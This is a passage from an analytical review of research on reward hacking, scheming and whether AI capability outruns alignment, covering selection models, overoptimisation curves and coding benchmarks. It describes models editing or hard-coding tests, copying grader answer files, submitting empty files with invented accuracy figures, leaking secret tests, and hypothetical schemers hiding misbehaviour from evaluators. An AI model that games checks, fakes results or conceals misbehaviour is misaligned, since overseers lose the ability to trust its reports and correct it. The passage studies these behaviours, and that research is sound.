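Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, drop the requirement of an internal search. They consider any computation that affects an AI's actions, and ask which ones training strengthens because of the behaviour they cause. They define a motivation as a tendency to choose actions that the AI expects to lead to some result. Like the CoinRun agent's "goal", a motivation in this sense describes behaviour and not a mechanism inside the system.

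Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. They draw a causal graph in which the agent's actions affect the tests passed and the reward model's score, and so the reward. Training then strengthens whatever computations led to well-rewarded actions, which gives those computations influence over the agent's behaviour after release. That influence has further consequences, such as long-term power. One finds how strongly training favours a motivation by following the arrows from the actions it produces to influence after release.

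Suppose the agent faces ten tests, one of which is wrong, so that only incorrect code can pass all ten. Leaving the reward model aside, four motivations would fare as follows:

| Motivation | What the agent does about the wrong test | Reward | Behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing what the developers intended | Keeps the code correct and fails the test | 9 | As intended |
| Getting reward | Passes it, because it adds a point | 10 | Probably keeps doing whatever earns a good score |
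| A long-term goal that requires influence (scheming) | Passes it, so that training preserves the goal | 10 | Seeks power that would serve the goal |
| A mixture of drives tied to particular situations | Passes it, out of a habit of special-casing failed tests | 10 | Depends on the mixture |

The last three motivations tie for the highest score because each leads to the same actions during training, so the reward can't distinguish between them. The intended motivation scores lower only because a test is wrong. If developers corrected the test, or told the agent during training that special-casing was acceptable, the intended motivation could tie with the others.

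Other influences must then determine which motivation emerges. A single goal that applies everywhere may be simpler to represent than many separate drives. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which might favour scheming. A commenter objected that such counts mean little without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. Drives tied to particular situations are faster, since they need no reasoning about training. A schemer that only pursues reward during training might lose the unused reasoning behind that pursuit and become a plain reward-seeker.

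Capability affects which motivations can reach the top score. Scheming scores well only if the agent can work out what training rewards and recognise when it is safe to act differently. A clumsy schemer gets detected, and training removes the tendency. Separate drives need less intelligence but do worse in unfamiliar environments, where an agent that understands the scoring can work out what to do. More kinds of motivation can therefore produce excellent scores as systems improve. In this respect, the model supports the claim of growing variety quite well.

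However, real training rarely reaches the top score. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current AI systems probably finish RL without learning certain hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. Their model also leaves out the possibility that an AI changes its motivations by reflecting on them, which they acknowledge could matter a great deal in advanced systems.

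### From padded answers to edited tests

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), starts from the observation that a grader reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number. Very different answers can therefore get the same score, and optimisation favours whichever is easiest to produce.

They arrange the resulting exploits on four levels. At the lowest, a system exploits surface features that graders tend to reward, such as length or agreement with the user. At the second, it takes shortcuts in reasoning, guessing the answer and inventing a derivation, which scores as well as a real one if the grader checks only the answer. At the third, it targets the grader itself, for instance with text that makes an AI judge approve regardless of quality. At the highest, it alters the scoring environment, for example by rewriting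 a software test so that it always passes.

Wang and colleagues argue that systems move up these levels as they become more capable. This is plausible for deliberate exploits, since a system can pad an answer out of habit but needs some idea of how a judge works to manipulate it on purpose. But the survey also links each level to a typical setting: surface features to training on human preferences, reasoning shortcuts to training on checkable answers, manipulation of graders to learned or AI judges, and environmental tampering to agents that use tools. A mediocre coding agent with permission to edit a test file might stumble on that exploit during RL and learn to repeat it, while a brilliant chatbot without tools can't edit the file at all. The level a system reaches therefore depends on what developers let it access as well as on what it can work out.

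### Which sources need a more capable system

The same question applies to each possible source of pressure:

| Source | What it favours | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Behaviour that scores well in training | A design choice, possible with very weak systems |
| Learned graders | Answers the grader rates highly | A design choice; deliberate manipulation takes capability |
| Run-time search | The best-scoring of many outputs or plans | A design choice, possible with almost any model |
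| The model's own planning | Plans that serve a learned goal | Enough capacity to learn a search, and tasks that reward it |
| Developers' choice of which model to keep | Versions that do well in evaluations | A design choice; hiding faults on purpose takes capability |
| Users and markets | Products that people go on using or buying | A system useful enough to attract customers |
| Other agents | Goals that spread between systems, or behaviour that others reward | Contact or shared memory; persuasion and bargaining take capability |

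Pressure from the model's own planning is the only kind that needs a minimum level of capability to exist, and that minimum may be low. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the internals of a small network that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban through RL. The network stores future moves in particular channels of its memory, extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drops paths that run into obstacles. Erasing the contents of the 59 channels that store these paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

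Taufeeque and colleagues regard this network as a real learned optimiser. Its internal path values differ from the reward because they ignore length, while the reward subtracts 0.1 for every step. The difference is harmless because shorter paths usually connect first, so the network usually chooses them anyway. They consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

Size does seem to help with search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a search procedure that transformers, the networks behind language models, can run, and proves that training on suitable examples can find it. With k layers, the procedure looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 3 steps for 4 layers and 129 for 10.

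But bigger models do not always plan in the same way. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, had language models complete rhyming couplets. In all three model families they tested, information about the coming rhyme became easier to detect at the line break as models grew. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when writing the second line. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, kept using the last word of the first line.

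Users and markets can exert pressure on very simple products, and the pressure need not be strong. *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI* considers organisations whose success depends on politicians who look only at easily measured results. These organisations do better by pursuing those measurements instead of the politicians' real goals. But politicians themselves seem to face only weak pressure to chase such measurements, since they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP.

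Contact between agents matters more as they become able to influence one another. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how one running copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal and pass it to others through shared memory. Outsiders could also offer rewards to an AI that is easy to satisfy.

So most of these sources come from how people build and use a system. In practice, more capable systems will still tend to have more of them, because nobody gives a large code base to a model that can't program, and developers turn to learned graders when outputs become too complex for simple rules. That connection depends on decisions that developers could make differently, though doing so would usually make the system less useful.

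### Counting sources and comparing their strength

The number of sources depends partly on how one describes them. Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022) treats scenarios about runaway AI, economic competition and coordination failures as versions of a single mechanism, powerful optimisation of unknown extent that nobody can interrupt in practice. One could instead count every reward function in a training run as a separate source and get a very large number for the same system.

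A more useful test is whether fixing one source leaves another in place. By this test, a faulty reward and a learned goal are distinct, because correcting the reward would have stopped the boat from circling, but a correct reward did not fix the CoinRun agent's goal. A reward model and an AI judge that share a bias towards long answers might count as one source, because the same correction would fix both.

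Conjecture points out that the general mechanism is at least as probable as any one scenario, so ruling out a single story about AI risk doesn't rule out the risk. But the pressures don't necessarily add up, because some work against each other. For example, training may favour models that game a test, while developers reject the models they catch doing so. One way to catch them is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeking model should accept the offer, even if this stops its release. Similarly, a reward-seeking model whose job is to monitor a copy of itself has good reason to report the copy's misbehaviour.

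Opposing pressure can change the problem as well as reduce it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns that selecting against visible reward-seekers could leave models that care about keeping their influence and turn down the reward to avoid discovery. Suppose 100 training runs produce 50 models with the intended motivation, 45 that game rewards openly and 5 that conceal it. A test that rejects 90% of the open cases and none of the others leaves, on average, 50 models with the intended motivation, 4.5 open cases and 5 concealed ones. The share of bad models falls from 50% to 16%, but concealed cases rise from a tenth of the bad models to more than half.

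A new route may also go unused, in which case it adds no pressure. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an AI that tries a hack early in training, gets caught and stops trying. It may then never discover a subtler version that would have been rewarded. This objection is weaker for goals that spread. If one copy of a model can pass a goal to the others through shared memory, the goal might have to arise only once, so a weak pressure towards it could be enough.

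## The argument that capability makes systems easier to align

A system capable enough to find a loophole should also be better at recognising that nobody wanted it to use one. Optimists about alignment think this improved recognition matters more than the greater ability to find loopholes. In their view, many of the classic failures happened because early systems had no way to infer what people meant, which more capable systems can do.

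### Understanding what people want

The boat-racing agent had a score to maximise but no notion of what a race is for, whereas a modern language model has learned from enough text about races, rules and cheating to explain why going in circles misses the point. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) makes this case using the legend of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved because his food did too. It argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually prefer, which nobody could do ten years ago. If so, failures that come from misreading an instruction should become rarer as models improve. SpecBench, a test of specification gaming, does find smaller gaps between measured and real success in stronger models.

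Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, expects a system's good behaviour to carry over to new situations better than its skills do, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that skills will carry over better and the system will end up skilfully pursuing a proxy. Checking a proof, for example, takes less work than finding one, and small children know what they want, even in situations that are new to them, long before they can get it. In machine learning, a reward model is often a small layer on top of a large model, which suggests that the large model already contains most of what judging an answer requires. A cautious system can also treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, but to plan well it has to handle uncertainty exactly right.

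Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of both sides of the dispute, illustrates the optimists' point with the example of a super-plague. A person can be firmly against making one without having any idea how to do it. Likewise, if people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody knows how to do yet, and the AI would already have those preferences when it became able to do them.

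But the comparison with proofs is too favourable to reward models, which are much easier to fool than formal proof checkers. Under strong selection, even rare errors can undo much of the gain, as in the scoring bug example. Millidge accepts that a reward model may have weak points that a system could find through unrestrained optimisation, especially if the system is much more powerful than the reward model, as it usually is. The argument therefore gives some reason to trust a system's values in ordinary decisions, but much less reason to maximise them.

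### Correcting each generation

Optimists also expect progress to be gradual enough for developers to fix each model's faults before they build the next. One reason is that greater accuracy requires far more computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the computing power needed for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling the accuracy would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Better algorithms could make progress much faster than this suggests, particularly if AI systems help to invent them.

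Alignment methods also seem to survive changes in how developers build models. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) lists eight alignment methods, such as RL from human feedback, and eleven advances in capability, such as better rules for balancing a model's size against its training data. Pope does not expect any of the advances to ruin any of the methods. A new architecture might change which settings work best for human-feedback training, but developers could find new ones through ordinary engineering. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the main exception because a new architecture may work differently inside.

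Pope is more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data. Data shapes a model's values far more than architecture does, and a loop in which models write data for later models could move them away from human values. Pope still considers the risk manageable, because training a model to do something mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances.

These are forecasts rather than measurements. Correction also works only for faults that developers can see while a model is still weak enough to correct, which would exclude the treacherous turn described earlier.

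### Reward as reinforcement

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that "reward is not the optimisation target". Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations need not be about reward. On this view, much of the worry about optimisation pressure rests on a mistaken assumption, that a system trained on a reward comes to seek that reward and seeks it more strongly with more training.

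The update rule of a simple RL method makes this clearer. After each action, the parameters change by

learning rate × reward × ∇ log π(action | situation),

where π(action | situation) is the probability that the system gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. The reward is only a multiplier. It determines how far the parameters move, and the system doesn't have to know that it exists.

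Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is probably recognising rubbish and steering an arm, so the update strengthens those computations. The robot might later work out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press buttons and would clear away less rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people avoid cocaine because they know what it would do to them.

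Training can also reinforce only what a system tries. Take the earlier coding agent, which can earn 9 points with correct code or 10 by gaming a faulty test, and suppose it games the test with probability p. If a single parameter (the log-odds of gaming) controls the choice, the average push towards gaming is

p(1 − p) × (10 − 9).

This is 0.25 when the agent exploits the faulty test half the time, but only about 0.001 when it does so once in a thousand attempts, so the same test exerts about 250 times less pressure in the second case.

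If Turner is right, stronger training makes a system more reliable at rewarded behaviours it has already tried, which can include exploits. But it need not create a general drive to raise the score, which would make the system look for exploits in every new task. Turner counts a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model that hard-codes the expected answers to a test has gamed its specification, but this doesn't show which it would choose if it could have only the reward or the completed task.

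Critics reply that a system that understands its situation well will score higher by doing whatever it expects the grader to reward, as in the coding example, so training should favour that policy. Turner answers that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always accompanies it, such as a finished task. That answer holds only when the grader is accurate, which it was not in the coding example.

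Turner has also withdrawn the original argument's assumption that an agent would learn to care about its tasks long before it learned about reward, as people come to love their friends before they learn any neuroscience. Language models already have a concept of reward when RL begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary RL will not produce them spontaneously.

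*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and that another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the opposite. The grader gap is the rate at which the first copy uses list comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. It is positive if the model follows the grader's preference and negative if it follows the other authority's.

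They applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an RL run that trained for capability, with no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise over the run, while gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed fairly flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task, and how often it kept the promise depended on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or success. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

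This is fairly strong evidence against the most reassuring reading of Turner's thesis. The models responded to preferences they had only read about, so RL did more than strengthen habits that had earned rewards. The evidence doesn't show that the models value reward for its own sake, because the method can't distinguish that from pleasing the grader to serve some other goal. It also doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of capability, since both presumably increased during the run.

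### The dispute over evolution

The claim that capability will outrun alignment draws heavily on one historical case, human evolution. In ancestral conditions, hunger and sexual desire served reproduction well enough without anyone aiming to reproduce. Soares points out in *A central AI alignment problem* that once humans could invent things, their abilities carried over to Moon landings, for which they had never been selected. But the link between their desires and reproduction weakened, and they invented condoms.

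Soares expects AI to take a similar "sharp left turn". At some point, he predicts, a system's abilities will generalise far enough beyond its training for it to master fields such as bioengineering and psychology, and the good behaviour its developers had praised will prove shallow. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, much as different sums teach the same arithmetic, but that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards those of its developers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, makes the same point when he says that reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs but not at wrong goals.

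Pope replies that the human case was special because capability took off when culture began to preserve some of the vast amount of learning that death had previously erased. Suppose a brain makes two learning updates a second for a 20-year generation. That is about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes one small step, but in most species the results are lost at death. Even if human culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would have accumulated information about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

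AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of training billions of short-lived learners and deleting them. Pope argues that to recreate what happened in human evolution, they would have to give an inner learner about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that shapes it, leave human values out of the inner learner's objective and never intervene. Pope also denies that humans show how a trained system behaves in a new environment, because people today grow up with contraception and ice cream and so are fresh training runs under new conditions.

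Critics doubt that anyone understands human history well enough to support Pope's argument. Many animals already pass on learned behaviour, for example by letting their young imitate them, so the bottleneck may never have been as tight as Pope supposes. Culture might instead have taken off after a single discovery, such as symbolic language, and a similar discovery could come suddenly in AI. Some people also dispute that evolution's "alignment" failed, since there are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, although birth rates in rich countries have fallen below replacement level.

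A further revision compares AI training with selective breeding, because developers, like breeders, choose both the environment and the traits they reward. This comparison is more encouraging because, over thousands of years, dogs have developed lower baseline levels of stress hormones than wolves and stronger hormonal responses to human faces, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Training is also more precise than breeding. It adjusts every parameter in response to each example instead of relying on useful mutations, and a language model can represent an idea like "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome encodes.

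But breeders may end up with dogs that misbehave when alone, just as developers who reject only visible reward-seekers may end up with hidden ones. It is also unclear what a dog would do with superhuman intelligence, and it might replace its owners with artificial ones that played with it more.

The analogies are weaker evidence than either side tends to suggest. Evolution shows that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that aims at it, and breeding shows that people can shape animal behaviour within familiar limits. Pope's reply mostly weakens the case for a sudden jump in capability, but leaves open whether goals would carry over if capability grew much more slowly.

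### Understanding an aim and adopting it

The optimists' evidence that a system understands something does not establish that it will act on that understanding. A language model can accurately describe kindness without being kind, just as it can describe a villain's motives without sharing them. Soares is therefore little reassured when models answer moral questions well, since capable models should do so whatever their goals. Similarly, people who learn that evolution selected them for reproduction do not usually respond by giving up contraception.

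*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026) explains why the gap might persist as systems improve, using two hypothetical models. The first happened to learn from its training data that logarithms almost always begin with the digit 2. When it uses this rule to design a bridge, the simulated bridge fails, and the model can trace the error and correct itself. The second learned to be nice but also to make people psychologically dependent on it, because dependent people gave slightly better ratings. It may notice this tendency, but there is no comparable failure to reveal it as a mistake. Whether the model tries to change depends on what it already values, and it could as easily decide to stop being nice as to stop encouraging dependence.

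The same difference applies during training. Almost any difficult task makes a system more capable, even if developers set it up badly, but only a carefully designed task teaches the system their values. This is the most persuasive part of the pessimists' case, and it does not rely on evolution. But it assumes that the model has no strong wish to have the values its developers intended. A model with that wish would treat evidence about its developers' intentions much as the bridge designer treats the failed simulation. Developers would first have to instil the wish, and they have had some success with related traits. OpenAI found that rewarding beneficial behaviour in a small part of a model's RL data also improved the model's behaviour on unrelated alignment tests.

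Byrnes thinks present-day evidence could be misleading even if supervised systems are well aligned. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on them without new data from outside. Byrnes argued in early 2025 that publicly available AI models did not yet do all of this to any significant degree, mainly because a model that spotted an error could not permanently correct its own knowledge. A system that did all of this would keep discovering new options and ways of thinking, and so would keep creating situations that its training never covered.

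Byrnes replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes, so she gives them sensible drives, such as a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa as it was then, is satisfied, and leaves. When she returns, people have invented ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she gave them. They have the same brains and drives, and nobody retrained them, but their own discoveries gave the old drives new outlets. Pope's objection about wasted learning doesn't apply, because the story doesn't depend on how Ev made humans or how quickly they changed.

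Ev went 100,000 years without supervising anyone, but AI developers can supervise their systems. Byrnes agrees that this makes a big difference, but doubts that people can keep up. A scientist who understands every step of an AI's work can give feedback on each new option as it appears. But an AI that runs a company or a research programme by itself is useful because it works out things that its supervisors have not. Byrnes thinks that relying on good motives to survive all this learning is neither safe by default nor doomed.

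A comment on Pope's essay responds to this line of thought by questioning whether autonomous learning is special. The commenter argues that developers will keep using human data as long as it lasts and models learn more efficiently from it, and that a sudden jump would need a large and unlikely algorithmic breakthrough. This is a reasonable answer about speed, but Byrnes also expects the change to take longer than a single training run, and a system's goals could drift over several years of autonomous learning just as they could in a week.

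### Predictions that experiments could test

Good behaviour in current models will not settle the dispute, because both sides expect it. Soares says he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if systems passed important capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He admits it is inconvenient that most of the early warning he expects has already arrived and has not convinced the sceptics. The two sides do expect different results from some experiments. Pope proposed the first one below, and the others follow from the arguments above.

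| Experiment | If capability helps alignment | If capability outruns alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a capability advance to a model trained with an existing alignment method, then repeat the alignment tests | Small losses that ordinary engineering can repair | Small losses at first, then many methods failing together once abilities extend far beyond training |
| Measure the grader gap in models of different capability after the same RL training | The gap stays level or shrinks | The gap grows with capability |
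| Let a model learn by itself for a long period, with no correction of its values | Its choices in new situations stay close to what its developers intended | Its choices drift further the more it learns |
| Give a model one false belief and one slightly wrong value, then let it work and reflect | It corrects both, and stronger models do so more reliably | It corrects the belief and keeps the value, however strong it is |

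The last experiment may be the most useful for now, because it tests the supposed difference between beliefs and goals without a dangerous or superhuman system. Researchers would have to plant the value firmly enough to affect the model's decisions. They would also have to hide the test from the model, because one that had learned to please graders might otherwise drop the value only while it believed it was being watched.

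## Whether more capable systems game their objectives more

Researchers can test part of the claim directly by giving stronger and weaker systems the same flawed measure and comparing what they do. Early experiments used small networks and learned graders, while most of the recent ones use language models that write and run code. The results conflict, partly because the studies count different things.

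### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained RL agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward functions. Some weighted the right considerations wrongly, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others measured the wrong quantity, or measured the right one in too few places. For each flawed reward, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and scored the agents on both that reward and the true one.

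As the networks grew, true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly, at a size where the agents switched to a different strategy. In the clearest example, a car controlled by the agent has to merge into highway traffic made up of human-driven cars. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road so that it didn't slow the others.

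Some made-up numbers show why this strategy raises the reward. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car merge would slow all 21 to 25. If that car stays on the slip road instead, 20 cars do 30 and one does 0, for an average of 28.6. The flawed reward is therefore higher when the car doesn't merge, although the people in it never get to work. Improving the merge bit by bit would not lead to this strategy, so the behaviour of the small networks gave little warning of it.

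In the other four cases, larger networks did no such harm. In Riverraid, one reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their true score rose. (Some agents also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without firing.) A flawed reward did damage only when it favoured a different strategy than the true objective did and the agent could find that strategy.

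Pan and colleagues also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, but tested each in only one setting. True reward fell as each increased, though only slightly with better observations. The effects of strengthening an agent can differ depending on the method. With a Riverraid reward that penalised jerky movement too little, true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it did fall with longer training under what appears to be the same reward.

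In most cases, the drop occurred even though the flawed and true rewards were still positively correlated on average. The sudden shifts were also hard to detect automatically. Pan and colleagues tried several detectors that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller agent, and each scored below 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show that a tolerable reward can become harmful as capability increases, and that the change can be abrupt. They provide much less evidence about how often to expect this, because Pan and colleagues chose the nine rewards for their flaws and used networks that were tiny by present standards, including a trusted agent with a single hidden layer of four units.

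### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation pressure increases. Human ratings were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure the true reward.

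They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model and found that true reward R followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-n, R = d(α − βd)
- for RL, R = d(α − β log d)

In both, α describes how much true reward the system gains per unit of distance at first, and β how quickly the grader's errors eat into that gain. (The RL formula does not hold very close to the starting point, where it predicts an infinitely steep rise.)

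The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at n = 100, losing the whole gain would take about five million samples per question. The RL curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence. Best-of-n requires a lot of compute long before it does that much damage, whereas an RL run can keep drifting for as long as training continues.

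Larger graders had a smaller β. In the RL experiments, α hardly depended on the grader's size, so a larger grader mainly delayed and softened the decline. If α is three times β, for example, cutting β by 10% moves the peak about 40% further out and raises it by about a quarter. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fitted new results up to n = 60,000.

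*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters to test whether a more capable system exploits a given grader more. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. But its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true reward was almost the same. The researchers had expected the larger model to overoptimise sooner. One explanation they suggest is that this kind of training mostly reweights answers the model could already give, so a larger model starts from a better set of answers.

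That result is weak evidence against the claim. Gao and colleagues tested only two model sizes, and they call the evidence very preliminary in a summary of the work. The result also doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues, who let each network train to whatever score it could reach, so that their larger networks were both more capable and further optimised. Gao and colleagues instead compared models at equal divergence.

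Later work does not settle how model size affects overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve for RL also fits methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not remove the problem. Smaller models in those experiments relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that greater capacity reduces at least one crude kind of exploitation.

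*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. With M human comparisons and a divergence of K, performance grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds log M, more divergence doesn't improve performance. To benefit from twice as much divergence, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million.

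### Shortcuts in agents that use tools

The language models in those experiments only wrote answers. Models that run commands and edit files can also interfere with the scoring, and several benchmarks now measure how often they do.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up code and rebuilding damaged records. Every job had an honest solution, and the instructions never mentioned cheating or monitoring. One task was to pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done properly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found an index file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a machine-learning model. It read the program that checked submissions, noticed that the program never loaded the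 model, and submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. A selection of the models shows how loosely they follow ability:

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
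| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved nearly the same share of tasks, but Thaman detected exploits in more than a tenth of o3's runs and in none of Opus's. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate is only about 0.26, which could easily be chance with so few models.

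The kind of training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly to imitate good examples and R1-Zero by RL. Their exploit rates were 0.6% and 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. This is good evidence that RL-heavy training goes with more gaming, but as Thaman acknowledges, it doesn't isolate RL as the cause, because the models' post-training also differed in other ways. All 13 models tested are also well behind the current frontier.

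*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of ordinary programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification, for example by treating 7 as not prime. The models were told to follow the specification, so any model that passed the tests had cheated. More capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

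Cheating rates varied so much with the task and the instructions that these differences could easily hide a trend between models. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which involve repairing real software projects, when one test in each was wrong. On similarly altered contest problems, where it had to write a single short program, it cheated on 2.9%. The wording of the instructions mattered just as much. When the tests contradicted each other, a strict instruction to stop and report the problem reduced GPT-5's cheating on contest problems from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33% with the same instruction. Giving GPT-5 a way to abandon an impossible repair and ask for a human cut its rate from 54% to 9%.

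In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 hard contest problems and left most of the tests in a folder where the agents could read or edit them. GPT-5, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, hard-coded the answers once on the 145 problems with sound tests and four times on the nine with faulty or overly strict tests. They found no significant trend over time across ten models run in a common set-up, and among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell as capability rose.

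METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate on METR's software tasks than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Sol cheated too often for METR to measure its ability reliably. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Counting Sol's cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, so by that measure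 the worst cheater was not the most capable model. But counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do those tasks honestly.

The next OpenAI model appears to reverse the trend. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond what they were allowed to do when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0% of the time. OpenAI warns in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh this result against evidence that the model can recognise tests.

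METR had raised the same concern before Astra existed. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It wrote that much less misbehaviour in a later model could mean the model had learned to avoid detection. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* judges Astra to be more aligned than Sol in key ways but points to severe problems in monitoring it. The fall from 48.2% to zero is still evidence that gaming doesn't have to rise with capability. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders found the same fall on tasks that OpenAI had not designed.

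### Visible and hidden scores

Other experiments score the same work on two measures, only one of which the system can see. They treat the difference between the scores as the amount of gaming, without trying to identify cheating.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features as a user would. For a database, for example, the visible tests checked grouping rows and joining tables separately, while a hidden test might require both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets.

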